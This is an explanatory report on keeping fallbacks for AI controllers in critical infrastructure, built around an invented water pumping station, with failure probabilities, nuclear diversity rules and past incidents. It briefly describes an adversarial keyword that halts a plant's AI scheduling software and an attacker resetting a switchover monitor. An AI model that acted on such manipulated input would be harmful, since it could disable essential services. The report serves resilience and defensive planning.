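The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worried about such failures since before most plants had computers. Its guidance for staff who review digital control systems, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), warns that a digital upgrade can connect functions that used to run on separate equipment, which may then share communications, networks, controllers, power supplies or operators' screens. An AI component can add cloud services and a software supplier to that list. The table shows what the AI controller and the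 PLC might share at a station like the invented one.

| Shared | How one event can disable both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A stuck level sensor misleads both controllers | A second sensor of another type for the PLC |
| Network | A broken network switch cuts both off from the pumps | Direct wiring from the PLC to the pumps |
| Power | A surge stops both controllers | A separate circuit and battery for the PLC |
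| Credentials | An attacker with one engineer's password changes both | Separate accounts, and a physical lock on PLC changes |
| Cloud services | An outage stops the AI and the remote screen that staff use to start the PLC | A start button at the station |
| Vendor | One faulty update reaches both products | Different suppliers, or updates weeks apart |
| Design assumptions | Both designers assumed the town never draws more than 500 m³ an hour, and a large fire draws more | A check of the assumption against records and emergency plans |
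| Staff | The only technician who understands either controller is away | A second trained person |

Extra cables and sensors won't fix the problems in the last two rows, and a drawing of the plant won't show them. To find them, the assessor has to ask the designers what they assumed and ask the manager which staff are on call.

A second sensor can also create a problem by disagreeing with the first. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) note in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. If one level sensor at the pumping station reads 1,950 m³ and the other 900 m³, the PLC cannot determine whether to stop the pumps or speed them up. With a third sensor, it could use the middle reading. A cheaper rule is to run the pumps at 350 m³ an hour and call someone to read the gauge on the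 tank. The level then changes by at most 150 m³ an hour, and the float switch still guards against an overflow.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for common-cause failures in identical equipment. Two identical channels each fail with probability Q when needed. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of these failures has a cause that disables both channels, and that the rest are independent:

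P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second about 0.008%, so both channels fail in about 0.108% of cases. If the channels failed independently, the figure would be 0.01%, so a modest share of common causes makes a double failure about eleven times as likely. A third identical channel would hardly help, because in this model the common cause disables it too.

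The model fits an AI controller and a PLC poorly. It uses the same failure probability, Q, for both, but they fail at different rates. If the AI fails in 5% of difficult events and the PLC in 2%, a β of 10% puts the probability that both fail at 0.70% using the AI's rate and 0.23% using the PLC's, and neither is correct. Engineers usually base β on experience with similar hardware, and there is no comparable record for pairs of trained models and PLCs. A single β also averages over causes as different as a software crash and a stuck sensor.

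### What the shared sensor does to the odds

It is better to ask how often the PLC fails in the events in which the AI has failed:

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(PLC fails, given that the AI has failed)

This example assumes that the invented station's AI fails in 5% of difficult events, such as storms, burst mains or sensor faults, and that its PLC fails in 2%. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of difficult events. But if the shared level sensor made the PLC fail in 30% of the events in which the AI fails, both would fail in 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%, which is 15 times as often. With 20 difficult events a year, the station would lose both controllers about once every three years instead of once every 50.

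The PLC can still look excellent. In 1,000 difficult events, it fails 20 times, and 15 of those failures occur in the 50 events where the AI also fails, a rate of 30%. In the other 950 events, it fails only five times, or about 0.5%. An operator who tests the PLC while the AI and the sensor are healthy will see a failure rate of about 0.5%, but a fallback has to work when the AI fails, and the rate is then 30%.

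Buying a better model may not help much either. If an improved AI fails 25 times instead of 50, but the PLC would have handled all 25 of the avoided failures, the station still loses both controllers 15 times. A separate sensor for the PLC would directly reduce these joint failures. If it cut the share of AI failures in which the PLC also fails from 30% to 4%, the joint failure rate would fall to 0.2%.

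The float switch reduces the risk of overflow but not the risk of an empty tank. Suppose that in ten of the 15 joint failures the sensor reads too low, so the pumps run too long, and in the other five it reads too high, so the pumps stop while the tank empties. If the switch fails one time in 100, it reduces the expected number of overflows from 10 to 0.1. The five events that empty the tank remain, and an empty tank was by far the more severe consequence in the station's assessment.

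A second float switch, low in the tank, could start a pump at a fixed speed without using the sensor, the PLC or the AI. If this switch failed in 2% of cases, it would reduce the five dangerous events to 0.1. It is cheap and probably the best purchase the station could make. But ice or limescale could jam both float switches, and the lower one needs electricity to start the pump, while the upper one only has to cut the power.

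### Separately written programs that failed together

Two controllers that share no equipment can still fail together if their designers made the same mistake. Duplicate hardware often works well because physical wear can strike different units at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions against immediately concluding the same about software, which fails because of design faults.

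Some engineers hoped to solve this with N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the computer runs all of them, and the majority decides. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

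Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, nearly ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures.

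One shared fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Such mistakes may also be more likely to survive testing.

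Voting still greatly reduced failures. According to figures in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three on about 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, as the usual calculation assumes, the group would have failed on only roughly 0.0001%.

The experiment drew sharp criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had turned out differently. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates existed,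 and that the study the critics relied on most had not reported a test of independence. A NASA study that one of the critics had worked on did test independence, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger case, but they acknowledged that their result comes from one small program and does not mean that multiple versions are useless. A trained model and a hand-written PLC program differ much more than 27 Pascal programs written from one document, so they probably share fewer faults, but they may still share a specification. If the water utility gave both designers the same outdated figure for the town's peak demand, neither the training method nor the programming language will correct it.

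An operator also can't easily prove independence by observation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. The pumping station needs much less reliability than that, but at 20 difficult events a year, observing even 1,000 would take 50 years.

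### How nuclear regulators require diversity

Nuclear plants have several redundant channels that can shut down the reactor. If all of them run the same software, one hidden fault could stop them all from responding. US regulators therefore want diversity, meaning that equipment with a different design can also shut down the reactor.

The General Design Criteria, which are part of federal regulations, set the basic requirements. As the NRC quotes them, designers of protection systems must use diversity in function, or in component design and principles of operation, "to the extent practical". Connections between protection and control systems must be limited so that they do not significantly impair safety. A reactor must also have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, one of which must use control rods.

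The policy on digital systems dates from 2023 and has four points, which the NRC sets out in *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (I&C stands for instrumentation and control):

1. The applicant assesses whether the whole facility, with the new digital system in it, has enough layers of defence and enough diversity.
2. The applicant analyses each postulated common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk analysis, or both.
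3. The applicant shows that each failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant to risk. Otherwise, the plant needs a diverse means of dealing with it.
4. The main control room has independent and diverse displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions, unless the applicant shows that another approach is as safe.

The diverse means may perform a different function from the system that failed, and it may be automatic or manual, as long as it acts in time. It doesn't need a formal safety classification if its quality is sufficient. But the applicant has to document why the same failure is unlikely to disable it. At the pumping station, the float switch would pass this test for overflows.

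The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, so reviewers ask what would happen to the plant if one occurred. The guidance also covers the opposite fault, in which software starts a safety function when it isn't needed. The NRC mentions a published method for scoring a system's diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that a score alone should not justify a design.

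The US rules are becoming more flexible. The 2023 policy already lets an applicant use a risk analysis to argue that a diverse automatic system is unnecessary. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC unveiled Part 53, a final licensing rule that suits any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analyses to determine safety requirements. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC also proposes to let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. A risk analysis can direct money to the most serious dangers, but it is least dependable for common software faults because their probability is hard to estimate.

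A water utility cannot afford a nuclear licensing review, but its staff can do the central exercise of one. They assume that the AI and everything that shares a part, a supplier or a password with it have failed at the same time, and then list what still works.

### When the safety system is the target

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and targeted its safety instrumented system. They reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and from there tried to install malicious code, later named TRITON, in the controllers. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down safely, which led to an investigation that uncovered the attack. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had reportedly left it in the position that allows changes.

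The attack involved no AI component and did not cause an explosion or a release of gas. It still matters for anyone who relies on a separate safety layer because, with that layer disabled or altered, a second attack on the ordinary controls could have pushed the plant past its limits with nothing to stop it.

The earlier probabilities are also misleading when there is an attacker, because they describe faults that coincide through shared causes, and an attacker can deliberately disable the fallback first. If the AI controller and the PLC at the pumping station share a password, the chance that the PLC fails once an attacker has taken over the AI is close to 100%, however reliable it has been in storms. A different brand of PLC would slow the attacker down, but separate accounts and a locked key switch would help more. An attacker would have to go to the tank to disable the float switch.

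The monitor that triggers the switchover needs the same protection as the fallback. If the AI's supplier can change the monitor's thresholds remotely, an attacker inside the supplier's network could set them so that the PLC never takes over.

### Whether a second AI model can be the fallback

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) proposes redundant systems that do not rely on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a broad range of tasks. In its example, an aircraft whose landing gear depends on an AI system must also have a mechanical or hydraulic way to lower the gear. The paper warns that a weakness in a model's architecture or training can cause common failures in infrastructure, and describes a chemical plant where one adversarial keyword in the scheduling software halts cooling or mixing.

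The proposal is one entry in a catalogue for standards writers, and it comes with no test results or cost estimates. Its general principle, that a redundant system should not depend on whatever made the original fail, is more useful than its exclusion of general-purpose AI. That exclusion is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a fallback independent. The pumping station's PLC contains no AI, and the shared sensor can still disable it.

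A second AI model could preserve more of the first one's performance than a PLC can, and it would be easy to obtain, but it wouldn't necessarily be independent of the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program so cheap that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. However, Gipiškis and colleagues point out that many products build on the same few large models and on similar data. Twenty-seven programs written by one language model could well have more mistakes in common than 27 programs written by 27 students.

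How much a second model helps depends on why the first one failed. If the first model's supplier has an outage or withdraws the model, a second model from another supplier can take over, as long as the two do not run in the same data centre. If the town's demand has changed since training, a second model trained on the same records will probably be wrong in the same direction. A stuck sensor would cause errors in both models, and an altered input might do the same.

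A second model may be more useful as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that each ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference disconnected computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew continued with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, any disagreement turned the signals red. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because something simpler took over. At the pumping station, a disagreement between two models could hand control to the PLC. The comparison would miss any error the models share, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct.

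A second AI model can therefore serve as the first fallback if the main one has an outage or is withdrawn, but it should not be the last fallback where a failure could injure people or cut off an essential service. Fixed logic cannot do some tasks, such as summarising thousands of maintenance notes, so people would have to do a reduced version by hand. It can control water pumping, so if the town buys a second model, it should keep the PLC connected and give the PLC its own level sensor.

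## Can people still run the service without the AI?

If the AI controller and the old PLC at the pumping station both fail, someone has to run the pumps by hand. After cyberattacks, staff in Ukraine's power grid and at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to run their equipment by hand. Many emergency plans assume that people can always step in.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument against assuming that people can still run an automated process themselves. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who get the hardest cases and lose the routine work that kept them in practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new set point smoothly and with few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Operators who have only watched screens for years may have lost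 their skill in this way. When a person has to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the task requires more skill than normal.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and warns that some users may never learn the skills they would need to intervene.

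Staff also lose practice when conventional automation, such as a PLC, starts and stops pumps for them. But an AI component may take over forecasting and planning too, so staff can lose practice in deciding what the equipment should do as well as in operating it.

### Staff, skill, information and time

A manual fallback needs enough people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A small utility will more likely have one technician on call. That is enough for a fault at one station, but a bad update could stop the AI controllers at ten stations on the same night. If the PLCs don't take over and each visit takes 45 minutes, the technician needs seven and a half hours to visit all ten.

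People who take over from the AI need to know how to operate the equipment and diagnose its faults, and they need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called out at night has not had that preparation.

Automatic control can make that information harder to get by hiding a fault. Suppose a pipe at the invented station leaks 90 m³ an hour. The AI controller pumps an extra 90 m³ an hour, so the tank level looks normal. The leak shows up only in the pump flow, or when the town's demand rises so far that the pumps can't keep up. A screen that shows only the level would mislead the technician about the problem.

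Finally, people need time to respond. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### Why supervising the AI is poor practice

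Many operators expect staff to keep up their knowledge by watching the automation, but people tend to check a system less closely because it usually works. This tendency is called automation complacency. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making staff write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

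A supervisor also has trouble judging a model's decisions. If the utility bought the AI because it schedules pumps better than people do, the supervisor can see whether a schedule looks acceptable but can't easily tell whether it is right.

### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. They flew some stretches on autopilot, some by hand with computer guidance, and some by hand with only the basic instruments.

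During arrival, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases when using the autopilot, 23% when flying by hand with guidance, and 15% when using basic instruments. These differences were not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 ever practised flying without the autopilot or the guidance.

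The pilots did much worse at navigation, when they had to follow a route without the flight management computer, something none of them practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must abandon the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a recorded error. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but many lost track of where the aircraft was or what had to happen next.

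The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then introduced instrument faults. When the altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots came close to a stall.

The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand with basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This is consistent with complacency, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot show that inattention had eroded their skills.

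The study had no group of pilots who flew without automation, and it did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they lost because of automation. Cockpit automation in 2014 was also conventional software, not a trained model. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is still useful for infrastructure. A technician will probably remember how to close a valve, but may struggle to work out which valve to close when the instruments disagree.

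### Doctors after three months with AI

The most discussed evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare 795 procedures from the three months before its introduction with 648 procedures done without AI in the three months after.

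The share of procedures without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other changes may explain some or all of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of later procedures, a smaller share than they had found unaided before. That suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed too, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is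 hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets a different colonoscopy study as reassuring.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have forgotten anything, since three months is a short time for people with an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less focused and less motivated when it was off. A pump operator could react in the same way, and would then need to pay closer attention rather than retrain.

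Randomised trials give firmer evidence that help from AI can reduce people's later unaided performance, but only over the short term and on much simpler tasks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three trials by Liu and others (2026), a different team from the grid researchers, in which people lost an AI assistant without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The trials don't show how years of AI use would affect a trained grid operator.

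### What is known about control rooms

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in a setting closer to infrastructure, a simulated formaldehyde plant. They had to deal with failures such as a broken automatic pressure control. Four groups of 23 received different levels of support, and one group had an AI system that advised on decisions. In the hardest of the three scenarios, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. Some measures of behaviour from the simulator's logs helped predict whether a person would respond correctly.

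The experiment studied how to help people during a takeover. No group lost an AI tool it had grown used to, so the results can't show whether such tools erode skill. The participants were also students with an average age of 25, who had little existing expertise to lose.

Before-and-after measurements of working grid or water operators are hard to find, probably in part because few have used AI for long. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid operators' control rooms as "still in its infancy" and counts the Dutch tool GridOptions among the first in use. Utilities that are about to install AI could still collect this evidence by timing their staff on a few simulated faults before installation and repeating the test every year.

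### When to call someone to the pumping station

Suppose the technician needs 45 minutes to stop the pumps: 5 to answer the call, 25 to drive, 10 to find out what is wrong and 5 to act. At full speed the tank can gain 300 m³ in that time. With a sensor error of up to 40 m³, the call has to go out at a reading of

2,000 − 300 − 40 = 1,660 m³

This is above the normal maximum of 1,600 m³, so the technician can sleep on ordinary nights. With a 60-minute response time, it falls to the 1,560 m³ calculated earlier, so the utility has to call someone out on ordinary days or keep the tank less full. A response time of up to 54 minutes avoids this.

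Loss of skill can use up those minutes even if travel time stays the same. A technician who no longer knows the station well might need 25 minutes instead of 10 to find the fault, which would turn a 45-minute response into a 60-minute one.

An empty tank is the worse danger, and it leaves even less margin. The town draws up to 500 m³ an hour, so the tank can lose 375 m³ in 45 minutes if the AI wrongly stops the pumps. To protect a reserve of 700 m³, the call has to go out while the tank still holds 1,115 m³ (700 + 375 + 40). The table compares human responses with the PLC's 6-minute switchover.

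| Response time | Act when the reading rises to | Act when the reading falls to | Usable part of the normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes (PLC) | 1,920 m³ | 790 m³ | 600 m³ |
| 45 minutes | 1,660 m³ | 1,115 m³ | 485 m³ |
| 60 minutes | 1,560 m³ | 1,240 m³ | 320 m³ |
| 90 minutes | 1,360 m³ | 1,490 m³ | None |

A 60-minute response time reduces the station's usable storage by almost half. If the response takes longer than about 81 minutes, no tank level leaves enough time to prevent both an overflow and a shortage. The float switch stops the pumps by itself, which relaxes the upper limit on the tank level but doesn't change the lower one. The utility can relax the lower limit at night, when the town draws only 200 m³ an hour and a call made with 890 m³ in the tank leaves enough time for a 45-minute response.

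A stuck sensor would defeat this alarm just as it would defeat the automatic monitor, so the alarm needs a sensor of its own.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

An emergency plan may rely on the on-call technician to switch the pumps to hand operation. That may have been possible when the plan was new, but the technician may have since retired, or a contractor may have removed the hand switch during a refurbishment.

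Shelby does not count a fallback without resources as a control, and applies the same test to human oversight. The company must have staff for the manual work who can do it without the AI and who do it often enough to keep the skill. Otherwise the company has no fallback for that component, even if its register lists one, and Shelby recommends treating this as one of the most serious resilience findings. No experiment supports the argument, but it applies at least as well to a pumping station as to a bank, because a missing hand switch would make the manual plan physically impossible.

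Switching off the AI does not restore the abilities an organisation has lost. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what an organisation may face after removing an AI system: too few skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and less confidence in human decisions. Tacit knowledge is unwritten knowledge from experience, such as which pump needs a second attempt to start in cold weather. A utility that cuts operating staff because the AI saves labour should therefore weigh those savings against the loss of its fallback.

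A utility can identify a fallback that exists only on paper, at little cost, by calling in a technician unannounced at three in the morning. It records how long the technician takes to arrive, stop a pump and start it again. If this takes 70 minutes, a plan that assumes 45 is wrong.

### Practising without the AI

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose their manual skills, and recommends training and clear written procedures. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulation training and exercises. Neither source offers data on how well these measures work, so an operator must rely on older and less direct evidence.

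Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and a spreadsheet is enough for one that changes as slowly as a water tank. Operators need a realistic simulator to learn fast and precise reactions.

Switching off the AI at the pumping station tests the PLC, which takes over, but it gives staff little practice because they are still only watching. To practise manual operation, they have to disconnect both controllers and run the pumps by hand, using the tank gauge, for example for an hour at night when the tank is well filled.

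Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their control skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking progress and recognising abnormal situations. If utility staff are similar, yearly exercises are too infrequent to maintain fault-finding skills, and one every three months is a reasonable start.

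What staff practise probably matters as much as how often they practise. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the simulated faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The sample was small and the pilots reported their own practice, so this is weak evidence against drills, but it is a good reason to vary them. An instructor could freeze the level reading without telling anyone and see whether staff notice. CISA recommends teaching staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses and vibration, temperature or voltage readings. For example, a technician who hears the pumps running hard while the level reading stays flat has good reason to suspect the reading is wrong.

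Regularly scheduled work without the AI may not be enough either. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later procedures unaided, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Bainbridge held that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on the results, so staff should find out after each exercise what they missed. Planners could also write their own pump schedule once a week before seeing the AI's, then compare the two.

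Staffing rules can require such practice. The pumping station's utility could require two qualified people on call, each able to stop the pumps within 54 minutes, and let the qualification lapse after three months without an exercise in manual operation. If nobody has practised, gaps in the rota will show that the fallback exists only on paper.

### When manual operation adds risk or cost

People who run equipment by hand make mistakes, and Bainbridge's argument implies that out-of-practice operators will make more of them. A clumsy change of pump speed can damage pipes. In medicine, doctors could miss growths on a day without a helpful AI tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cautions that people and AI together are often more capable than before, that the field evidence for deskilling is thin, and that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests the opposite. A utility could therefore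 spend money and accept some danger to prevent a loss that might be small.

At the pumping station, a one-day exercise without the AI each month gives up only about 3% of the AI's yearly savings. The danger is also small, since staff can choose a quiet night when the tank is well filled and return control to the PLC if something goes wrong. Keeping an operator on site around the clock could easily cost more in wages than the AI saves. On a power grid, even a short live exercise might cause an outage, so simulators are the better choice.

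The objection is strongest for processes that need constant, precise adjustment. Engineers can design a manual task that needs little skill instead of training people to imitate the AI controller. The technician could set the pumps to a steady 350 m³ an hour, the same rate used when two level sensors disagree. If the tank starts at 1,300 m³, it stays within its normal range for at least two hours. The technician then only has to read the gauge every hour or so and stop or speed up the pumps when the level nears a mark painted on the tank.

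## What happened when infrastructure lost its automation or AI?

Published accounts of a trained model failing in a plant and an older controller taking over are hard to find. The best records of a fallback in use come from companies that lost conventional automation. This section covers two such cases, the 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity distributors and the 2019 attack on the aluminium company Norsk Hydro. It also covers two cases involving AI. In December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco, and in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models on the day it received a government order.

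### Ukrainian electricity distributors, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the remote controls of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, several people outside the companies operated the breakers through remote-access software. The companies believe the attackers had already obtained valid login details. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on OT security, reports that the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power.

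The distributors also lost much of the equipment they needed to reverse the attack from their control rooms. The attackers erased computers and corrupted the built-in software of devices that connect substation equipment to the network. They scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. CISA's team concluded that they did this to hinder repairs. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) adds that the attackers made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages.

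Staff switched to manual operation. This fallback shared little with the automation it replaced, because a worker at a substation can close a breaker without the control-room computers or network devices that the attackers had ruined. The staff also still knew how to work without remote control, a skill that people can lose after relying on automation for a long time.

The power came back after several hours. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three distributors, the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours. But all three companies were still operating under constraints when US officials published their account on 25 February 2016, 64 days after the attack.

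SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low because the outage was short and reached a very small share of Ukraine's consumers. The affected customers had no electricity until staff reconnected them. Their supply then returned to normal, but the company had to run its network with reduced capabilities.

Neither account includes the cost of the manual work, which can be considerable. Suppose a water utility loses remote control of ten stations like the hypothetical one and needs one person at each around the clock. At 4.2 full-time employees per post, it needs 42 people until remote control is restored. Few small utilities could supply that many for a week, let alone two months.

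CISA recommends that contingency plans assume the control system is actively working against safe operation, which is a harder test than switching the system off. At the pumping station, an attacker could keep sending full-speed commands while the technician tries to slow the pumps, so the technician needs a way to disconnect both controllers from the pumps before slowing them.

The US team based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence. But many separate interviews and documents were consistent with each other, and the main facts are not seriously disputed.

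### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware struck computer systems in most business areas of Norsk Hydro, which produces aluminium and renewable energy. The company isolated all its plants from the network, a step that operators should now plan for under the official CI Fortify guidance. According to BTW Media, some plants then could not connect to their production systems.

When a cyber-attack hit the aluminum company Norsk Hydro, people took over much of the work. The company said it had switched to manual operations "as far as possible" (Meyer, 2019, *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’*). Its Norwegian smelters and remelting plants ran with more manual work than usual.

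Most of Norsk Hydro's operations recovered before its computer systems did. Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* quotes a company update from a week after the attack, when most operations were running at normal capacity. Staff still had to check every PC and server, remove any malware, and rebuild the encrypted machines from backups. Manual work kept the plants running in the meantime, but the company needed the backups to return to normal.

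Production losses varied widely between divisions. Hydro reports that four business areas, including Primary Metal and Energy, produced close to normal with labour-intensive workarounds. One of the four, Rolled Products, had temporary stoppages on the first day. Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium profiles, did much worse. After a week it was producing at 70–80%, except for its Building Systems unit, which was almost at a standstill.

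A likely reason for the difference is that a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while staff at a plant that works to order have to know which customer wants which shape. Experienced staff can run a steady process with gauges and written procedures, but they can't remember thousands of orders. If this explanation is right, an operator should check which information its fallback needs, as well as which machines.

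The company estimated the financial impact of the first full week at 300–350 million Norwegian crowns (about $35–41 million), or 43–50 million crowns a day. Most of this came from Extruded Solutions. The largest cost therefore arose where manual work could not replace the lost systems, rather than from extra labour where it could. IMD's *Northmen vs. pirates*, a business-school case study, says the company refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems at an estimated cost of $50–70 million. This estimate may include lost production, so adding it to the first-week figure could count some losses twice.

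How much a factory's percentage loss of output would matter at an essential service depends partly on storage. If the hypothetical pumping station could deliver only 75% of its normal maximum, it would pump 450 m³ an hour against a peak demand of 500 m³. Starting from 1,300 m³, the tank would take 12 hours of continuous peak demand to fall to its reserve of 700 m³, so the town would probably notice nothing. A power grid has little comparable storage, so a 25% shortfall at peak demand would force operators to cut off customers.

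### Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The AI in Waymo's driverless taxis kept working, but support staff could no longer respond to the cars quickly.

A Waymo car is designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed.

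Even a small overload can produce long delays. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send 22 a minute, the queue grows by two every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about three minutes to reach a worker. This example is invented, but a procedure that works in small outages can fail in a large one for the same reason.

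Lost mobile coverage may have made the problem worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a car that loses contact can't get an answer however many people are on duty. Waymo attributes the problem to the number of requests, so it is hard to tell how much the network outages contributed.

The fallback for Waymo's cars was to stop. A stopped car is usually safe for its passenger, but at an intersection it can block everyone else. Waymo later suspended the service and parked its cars or called them back to their depots.

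Waymo (2026) gives the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at around 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

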